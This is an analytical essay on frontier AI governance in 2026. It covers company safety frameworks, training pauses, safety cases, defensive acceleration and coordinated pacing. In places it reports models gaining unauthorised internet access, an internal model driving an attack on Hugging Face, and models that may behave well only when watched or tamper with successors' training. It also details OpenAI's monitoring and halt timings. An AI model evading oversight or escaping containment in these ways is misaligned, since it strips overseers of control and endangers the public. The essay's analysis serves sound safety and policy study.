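Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them.

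Anthropic's original policy defined levels of danger and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment stayed in the policy through several revisions, though a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another company was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

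Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protection is worse than theirs.

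Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. A race is most dangerous in that situation, but Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored models from low to critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its score, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate threshold for further training. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, kept separate rules for release and development. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified the Critical safeguards, it is supposed to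 halt further development.

The 2025 revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor.

| | Commitment to stop in 2023 | Commitment to stop now | If a competitor lacks safeguards |
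|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development and release if the next level's safeguards aren't ready | Delay if clearly in the lead, or if less protective than competitors that have all shown strong safety | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI | Release at medium risk or lower, and develop further at high or lower | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | May relax its requirements, but not to the competitor's level |

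OpenAI's written policy keeps more of its original commitment to stop than Anthropic's does. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The 2024 footnote makes the change somewhat smaller, but an exception for emergencies is much narrower than a rule that applies only when competitors behave well.

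Anthropic's defense is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%, which falls to 7.8% if one company stops. But if the other four then become less careful, and the risk from each rises to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%. Anthropic's argument holds only if its absence would raise its competitors' risk by about that much, and the policy contains no estimate of this.

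Either company can change its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer propose revisions, and the board approves them. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have Critical capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and many other Astra jobs had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

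The halt was only partial, since some Astra training and testing continued under stricter rules. It also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI gave as its other reason for slowing down. The threshold may have contributed to the pause, but that accident had already shown what the models could do. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document, which mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

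In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). By then it had begun a second pause, and it did not train or evaluate its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet less than five weeks after the company announced stronger isolation. The pause was an improvement on July, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests within days of an incident it didn't understand.

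OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under a procedure announced in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the job. This process can take an hour, which is still short compared with the weeks that earlier faults went unnoticed. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

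Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations for the summer's slowdown, such as shutting out competitors, cutting excessive spending before going public, or running out of computing power. Outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from one caused by a shortage of computing power. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause set it back against competitors.

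The pauses were also short, lasting less than four weeks in total. Even if advanced AI would prevent every death and the pauses delayed that entire benefit by their full length, they would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points. The hold on the largest run may have had a larger downside.

### Arguments for safety in place of test scores

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally "safety cases", before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on them.

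A threshold test checks whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. A safety case breaks down the conclusion that a system is safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built this way. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults.

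Such an argument can be much stronger than any of its parts if the parts fail independently. If a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the total risk is 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only while it is being watched, and that this would defeat all three protections. The risk is then just over 5%, about fifty times as high. Anthropic lists a version of this problem among the limitations of its own argument, saying that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

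In other industries a regulator usually examines the safety case, but an AI company writes and accepts its own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments support outside reviewers and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

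### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is the clearest recent test of a conditional limit. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects the pace of progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. The company said it had reached this conclusion from its expectations of future models and its overall pace, and not from observations of current models.

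*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that expectations matter because, by the time models' test scores show faster progress, the research behind those models is already over. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how fast it expects them to improve.

Measurement would not have settled the matter either, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of 2. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that the company had already reached a factor of two by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably had not.

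Anthropic's 2024 policy would have barred it from training or releasing models past a threshold without adequate safeguards, but its current policy doesn't require it to stop when a model meets the threshold. The company plans to run ambitious security projects, record and analyze all critical AI development inside the company, test its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding ways around its own filters, and publish its progress subject to outside review.

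Anthropic completed some of this work on time. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 6 the company had built an automated system for attacking its own filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. It had started the security projects by April. The policy also recommends that all AI developers have a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't steal or misuse such models to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to have such an argument itself.

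There was very little visible response. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and the July version of the policy was still in force on December 2. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself.

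### Do companies rewrite limits when they bind?

Safety advocates can cite the timing of Anthropic's changes to its own limits. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next danger level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In February 2026, it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, nine months before it met the research threshold. It also revised the definition of that threshold in April and July. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet because steady progress would no longer count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

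Some revisions fixed mistakes in the policy rather than evading its limits. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because teams were rushing through frequent tests instead of improving them. The rule was written in 2023 about models that didn't exist yet, so it was bound to contain mistakes, and it would have been foolish to keep it unchanged.

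Anthropic also declared the research threshold met when it could have kept arguing that the evidence was unclear, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid its limits. But by then the declaration required much less of it than it would have earlier. A company could make its promises more credible by letting stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones only after six months. It could then still correct mistakes, but it couldn't decide to loosen a rule the week before a release and have the change apply in time.

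### Models withheld on suspicion

Accelerationists object that companies withhold useful models because of harm that nobody has seen. GPT-2 is their best example. They can also complain that the standard of proof drifts. If a company has to add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, and dangers get harder to rule out with every new model, then eventually every new model will need safeguards.

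How much users lose depends on the safeguard. Claude Opus 4 was available to users, but it refused to answer some legitimate questions about biology. That is a small loss if the filters also stop someone from making a weapon. Users lose much more when a model is withheld completely, so the complaint is stronger in that case. Both companies describe dangers that would justify holding a model back, but neither has anything like the second promise in Gan's model, a limit on how late a new capability may arrive. Anthropic has to explain every three to six months whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it doesn't have to estimate what people are losing because it hasn't released a model.

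A company could fix this fairly easily by publishing, whenever it withholds a model, what evidence would change its mind and a date by which it will decide again. It might keep withholding a dangerous model, but it would at least have to give its reasons.

### Models that only the company uses

As the Hugging Face attack showed, rules about release don't cover a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases". Anthropic's broader policy also addresses the risk that AI systems working inside an AI company could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish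 an analysis, so the model may have been at work for weeks before the analysis appears.

The problem has grown as companies hold more back. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

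Keeping the best models internal would undermine iterative deployment. The longer a company waits, the larger the jump when it releases one, and the less society will have learned from the weaker systems before it. Withholding a model also wouldn't slow the frontier much, because the company can still use it for research on the next one. Accelerationists would lose the model's benefits, and safety advocates would still face most of the danger they wanted to avoid. OpenAI's new review of models before staff use them addresses part of this problem, if the reviewers have the power to refuse approval. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

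## Speeding up protective technology first

A company that withholds a model holds back its useful abilities along with its dangerous ones. Another approach is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that vaccines arrive before engineered viruses and secure software before automated hacking. Its supporters care less about how fast technology advances overall than about which technologies come first.

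### Changing the order

Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could enforce a perfect ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how soon different technologies arrive. He wanted vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs to come before new biological weapons, for example. He considered a technology neutral for security if it helped attack and defense equally.

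Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. They suggest looking across a set of technologies to see which increase a particular risk and which reduce it. A technology can reduce risk by making a dangerous technology safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, by limiting the damage, as seat belts do, or by replacing the dangerous technology, as solar power replaces coal.

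The order of inventions is partly luck. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas.

Sandberg also reviews past bans. They tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body makes the decision. Bans on human cloning have held largely because hardly anyone wants a clone. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. Frontier AI needs enormous data centers, which makes it easier to control, but demand for it is immense and several companies and countries are building it.

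Protective technology has an advantage over a ban because it needs only one backer to be invented, while a ban needs everyone to comply. Suppose ten groups could each build something dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 40%. Now suppose ten foundations could each pay for a defense, and each has only a 30% chance of seeing its value. The chance that at least one pays is 97%. That second calculation covers the defense's invention and not its adoption. For example, one foundation can pay for a new vaccine but can't get every clinic to use it.

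Solar power is good evidence that people can speed up a protective technology on purpose. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. Early buyers, many of them subsidized, made panels cheaper for later buyers. But this took decades, and there may be less time with AI.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that delay does great harm and that the FDA is far too conservative. But he thinks the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer, for instance, is recovering because governments agreed to stop destroying it. He calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

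He wants four kinds of defense:

| Threat | Examples of what Buterin wants built |
|---|---|
| War and broken supply chains | Tools for living without distant suppliers, and internet service that needs little local infrastructure |
| Epidemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, and vaccines that local facilities can make within a month |
| Hacking | More secure phones and browsers, replacements for passwords, and ways to prove a fact about oneself without revealing anything else |
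| Scams and false claims | Fact-checks that people with opposing politics both approve, and markets for betting on what will happen |

Several weak defenses can add up to a strong one. Suppose that each person with a new virus infects four others. Air filters halve that to two. If 60% of infected people also test positive and stay home, infecting nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the epidemic dies out. Neither measure would be enough alone. Air filters also work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet.

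Buterin prefers defenses that people can use without trusting whoever is in charge. He thinks Switzerland was able to give so much power to its provinces partly because mountains made it hard to invade. Similarly, a society that can make vaccines quickly has less need to restrict people during an epidemic. He also distrusts central authorities as judges of danger, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

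His readers seem to share this distrust. In nine online polls, he asked whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or controlled by a single group with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small, and people who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably dislike central control more than most people do.

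Buterin describes d/acc as a more selective kind of effective accelerationism. He objects to that movement's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only if the strongest country will reliably be on the right side. He doesn't think spreading dangerous technology widely is a good alternative, because where attack is easier than defense, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

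He is also uneasy about a pause. He thinks that whoever cheats on a slowdown eventually gets ahead, and that d/acc, unlike a pause, gives AI developers something to build. But safety advocates replied that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for his defenses to be ready. In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he called this the most compelling argument against his essay. He proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that wasn't enough, creating the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time for building defenses. He considers both measures stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

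By November 2026 Buterin was arguing with people closer to his own side. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a plan in which careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on its safety, and release it at the last possible moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin replied that this is effectively the same as a nationalist race, because both plans rely on the good side getting there first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he called instead for spreading defensive capacity and broadening access to downloadable AI models.

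Those two requests can conflict. A downloadable model lets a small country defend itself without asking an American company for permission, but attackers get the same model, and nobody can recall it. Buterin accepts that danger because he is more afraid of a monopoly. Someone who thinks a single misuse could kill millions should be more reluctant to accept it.

### Adapting instead of controlling

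Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, reached a similar position from within the safety debate. In a 2025 essay she borrowed a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamists", who welcome a future that nobody plans, and "stasists", who want to keep things as they are or have experts direct change. Toner thinks AI could be extremely dangerous, but she worries that many plans for making it safe are stasist, because they rely on a few institutions to decide who may build or use it. She wants safety advocates to look for plans that preserve experimentation, criticism and competition.

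Toner has also suggested a practical way to do this. Other developers usually need some time to match a frontier model's new ability, which then becomes cheap and common. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She considers it unrealistic to contain dangerous abilities indefinitely, and would use the interval to prepare for their spread.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology", also from 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They expect AI to spread slowly too, because organizations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, since that would concentrate power and make a failure at any one of them more serious.

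They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords, and the text could be much the same. The better defenses are therefore often outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers.

Their argument about email is sound, but slow adoption offers less protection than it seems to, because a hospital may need a year to approve and install a new defense, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. It also offers no protection from a model still inside the company that made it, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

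### Giving defenders the stronger model

A company can get around part of the email problem by checking who is asking. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A security team can then ask Mythos to break into the team's own network, which Fable might refuse to do because an attacker could make the same request.

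Vetting leads to the same two errors as drug approval. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply, 990 of them honest and 10 of them fronts for attackers. If the company detects 90% of the fronts but wrongly rejects 20% of the honest applicants, it gives the model to 792 defenders and one attacker. A public release without safeguards would give the model to all ten attackers, and withholding it would help nobody. The vetted release looks best of the three unless that one attacker could do more harm than 792 defenders could prevent.

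Vetted defenders also help people who never apply. If the maintainers of a widely used program use Mythos to find a flaw and then fix it, everyone who installs the update is safer. But attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so people who don't update may be in more danger than before.

The length of the head start also matters. Suppose a hospital needs one month to find its worst flaws and five more to test and install the repairs, so a six-month lead over attackers is just enough. If competing developers speed up as much as METR found Anthropic had, the same gap in ability would last only three months, and the hospital would still be installing repairs when attackers got a comparable model.

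This arrangement has two other weaknesses. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards gains much of what Anthropic meant to keep for vetted customers. Vetting customers also does nothing about misbehavior by the model itself, such as the break-ins by Mythos 5, an earlier version.

### Strict tests for AI, faster trials for medicine

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes treating AI differently from the things people make with it. Frontier models would need to pass tests by a qualified outside body, much as new aircraft do in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only over those four risks, with protections against political favoritism.

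For medicine, by contrast, Amodei wants faster approval. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than regulators can handle. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. These simulations might predict whether a drug is toxic, pick the right dose, or replace some of the patients who would otherwise get a placebo. He adds that faster approval could help defend against biological attacks, so this is partly a plan for protective technology.

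Accelerationists and safety advocates could both support much of this. Suppose slower AI training delays the discovery of a drug by one year, and Amodei's reforms take two years off its approval. Patients would get the drug a year sooner than they would have without either change. An accelerationist could answer that regulators should speed up the trials and leave AI training alone, so that patients get it two years sooner. That is correct, because slower training still delays the drug by a year even when trials are faster. Faster trials do, however, bring forward the benefits of AI that already exists.

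The proposal also relies on AI making drugs safer and more predictable, which Amodei expects but can't yet show. A simulation based on older drugs might miss a danger like the heart attacks that Vioxx caused. Regulators could test the simulations first by having them predict the results of trials already under way.

### Technologies that help both sides

Inventors have a poor record of predicting how people will use their work. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to build stealth aircraft.

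Training AI models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which intensified the race to build more capable models.

Whether a technology is protective can also depend on how many people adopt it. Suppose attackers attempt 100 break-ins a year and 10% succeed. A new AI tool then lets them attempt 200, but only 4% succeed against organizations that use the tool to repair their own systems. If every organization does this, there are 8 successful break-ins a year, down from 10. If only half do, there are 14. The tool reduces harm only if more than five-sixths of organizations use it, and the actual threshold would be higher because attackers would look for organizations that don't use it.

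A government that had to label this tool "offensive" or "defensive" would be guessing. Companies could also try to use such labels to hold back competitors, which is the worry accelerationists have about regulators in general.

Buterin answers that people also disagree about what counts as freedom and still find the idea useful. People can recognize that air filters protect people and nerve gas doesn't, even if other cases are unclear. Sandberg thinks classification is most reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, but he admits that it works badly for general-purpose technologies. A frontier model is about as general as a technology can be, so it makes more sense to classify what people build with it than the model itself.

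Sandberg also prefers speeding up good technologies to blocking bad ones, partly because different funders can then back different ideas. If a foundation wrongly decides that a project is protective, it usually just wastes some money, whereas a mistaken ban takes a useful technology away from everyone. But the foundation's mistake can do much more harm if the project is dangerous. Some scientists make viruses more transmissible to prepare for epidemics, and a laboratory accident could start one.

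Defense may also be harder than attack at high levels of ability. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, an online response to Buterin, objects that a small lead in intelligence could give a very large offensive advantage. Amodei is especially worried about biology, where he thinks attackers have a strong advantage. Buterin has a type of defense for each of three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague and manipulating people. But an attacker needs only one of these defenses to fail. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about 73%.

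Buterin doesn't expect defenses such as air filters to be enough forever. In the long term, he hopes people will connect their brains to computers closely enough to keep up with AI, which is a much more speculative idea.

### Defenses that exist but haven't spread

Engineers can invent a defense in time, but it can still fail because people are slow to install it. From the 1960s, American nuclear weapons were supposed to have electronic locks that only a code could open. The military resented the locks and was slow to adopt them. According to one account that Sandberg cites, officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

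Sandberg gives quantum-resistant encryption as a clear example of differential technology development. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. Mathematicians anticipated this and designed new codes to resist it, and the US standards agency published the first approved set in August 2024. But *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that more than two years later, the US government and eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid switch to the new codes.

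Spies can record a message now and decode it once they have the means. Suppose that a message must stay secret for s years, that switching to the new codes takes m years, and that the old codes will fail in q years. Everything sent before the switch is complete stays secret for long enough only if

s + m < q.

If medical records should stay private for 20 years and switching to new encryption takes nine, the switch has to start 29 years before the old encryption fails. Few organizations plan that far ahead, and the date of failure is uncertain. Mowshowitz warns that AI will crack things in ways nobody had considered.

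To address the slow adoption of defenses, Buterin would consider making equipment owners liable for part of the damages if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to install defenses before an attack, and officials wouldn't have to choose the defenses for them. Liability would work best on companies with a lot to lose. It would have less effect on a small hospital that can't afford new equipment, and Buterin concedes that it wouldn't affect armies at all.

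## Slowing frontier AI by agreement

One company can't slow frontier AI on its own. If it slows its own work, customers and researchers may leave for a competitor, and a less careful developer may build an equally dangerous model a few months later. The accelerationist premise that rivals will not wait is therefore a serious objection to slowing down, even for people who think AI is dangerous.

### When it pays to race

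Suppose two developers can each either pace or race. If both pace, each gets a benefit of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 5. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which each developer loses 20, whoever is at fault. The chance of a catastrophe is q if one developer races and 2q if both do.

If the other developer paces, pacing is worth 6 and racing is worth 10 − 20q, so racing is better when q is below 0.2. If the other developer races, pacing is worth −20q and racing is worth 5 − 40q, so racing is better when q is below 0.25.

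| q | Both pace | Race while the other paces | Pace while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 8 | −2 | 1 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 22% | 6 | 5.6 | −4.4 | −3.8 | Do what the other does |
| 30% | 6 | 4 | −6 | −7 | Pace, whatever the other does |

When q is 10%, both developers race and end up with 1 each, although each could have had 6. Neither can fix this by pacing alone, so the objection about rivals is correct here. Between 20% and 25%, each developer will pace if it is confident that the other will, so a promise that outsiders can check might be enough. Above 25%, where the danger is greatest, the objection is weakest because a developer should pace even if its rival races.

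That assumes the developers know q. If one thinks it is 30% and the other thinks it is 5%, the first will pace and the second will race. An agreement has to bind the developer who is least worried, and that developer has the least reason to sign. The table also leaves out everyone except the developers. Customers might prefer a race because it brings them better models sooner, but they would also suffer in a catastrophe, as would people who aren't customers.

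Penalties can change the result. When q is 10%, a developer gains 2 by racing if the other paces and 3 if the other races, so a penalty of more than 3 makes pacing the better choice either way. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be more than 6, so better inspection allows a milder penalty.

Repeating the game also makes pacing more attractive. Suppose there are many rounds, and once a developer races, both race in every later round. When q is 10%, a developer that cheats gains 2 once and loses 5 in each later round. Pacing is then worthwhile if there is always at least a 29% chance of another round. Companies that release several models a year should easily meet that condition, unless they expect recursive self-improvement to let the winner of one round stay ahead for good.

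*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety. In the model, a bigger lead and less enmity between the teams both make the race safer. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. A leader ahead by 0.2 has a 20% chance of avoiding disaster if enmity is 1, and a 50% chance if enmity is 0.4.

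Their paper also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. This complicates the case for inspections and suggests that inspectors should report whether a company is keeping its promises without revealing how strong its models are.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, makes a case for leaving some races unregulated. In its model, developers copy whoever is doing best. In a short race, when the danger is low, society does better if everyone races; when it is moderate, regulation helps; and when it is high, developers become careful without regulation. In a long race, society can sometimes gain by encouraging developers to take more risk. The two-developer game can't produce those accelerationist results because it assumes both developers prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing even when q is zero.

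### The 2023 letter and coordinated pausing

The open letter of March 2023, organized by the Future of Life Institute, called on every lab to immediately pause its most advanced training for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. If they didn't pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

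More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The signatories asked developers to slow down, but they had no inspectors or penalties to change the developers' incentives.

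Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offered a more detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause related work and notify the others, who would also pause theirs. They would resume once they had analyzed the danger and added adequate safeguards. The plan could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law.

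Under this plan, a company that reports a dangerous model is less likely to fall behind, because its competitors have to stop too. But false alarms cause more delay. Suppose five companies each test four models a year, 10% of the tests raise a false alarm, and each alarm leads to a six-week pause. A company that stops only for its own alarms loses an average of 2.4 weeks a year. If every alarm stops all five companies, each loses an average of 12 weeks. A narrow definition of "related work" would reduce the loss.

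### Amodei's September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, after faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that AI companies needed to slow down. He still thought the 2023 proposal had been premature, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do have these abilities, and researchers can learn from their failures. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

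His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
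3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In the game's terms, this makes cheating easier to detect, although nobody has yet agreed on a penalty for it.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, writes that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed a slower pace of AI development, but Jensen Huang dissented. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so slower training could reduce its sales.

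The agreement was broad partly because people had defined so little. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers pacing more promising than a pause because people could slow AI down when it threatened to overwhelm institutions and speed it up when they were comfortable. But he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits their preferred rule wouldn't bring.

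### The November sequel and its speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was more specific. He proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
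3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The rules on assessment and testing would also cover models that a company never releases. The newest idea is the waiting period, which Amodei calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and suggests setting at 60 to 90 days.

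Suppose researchers have just finished a model that doubles their speed, and that without it they would need 120 days to build the next one. If they use it immediately, the next model takes 60 days. If they have to wait 14 days to use it, they do 14 days of work at the old speed. The remaining 106 days of work then take 53 days at double speed, for a total of 67 days.

| Waiting period | Time to the next model if the new one doubles research speed | Time if it makes research ten times as fast |
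|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

If the waiting period is w days and the new model makes research k times as fast, the wait adds

w × (1 − 1/k)

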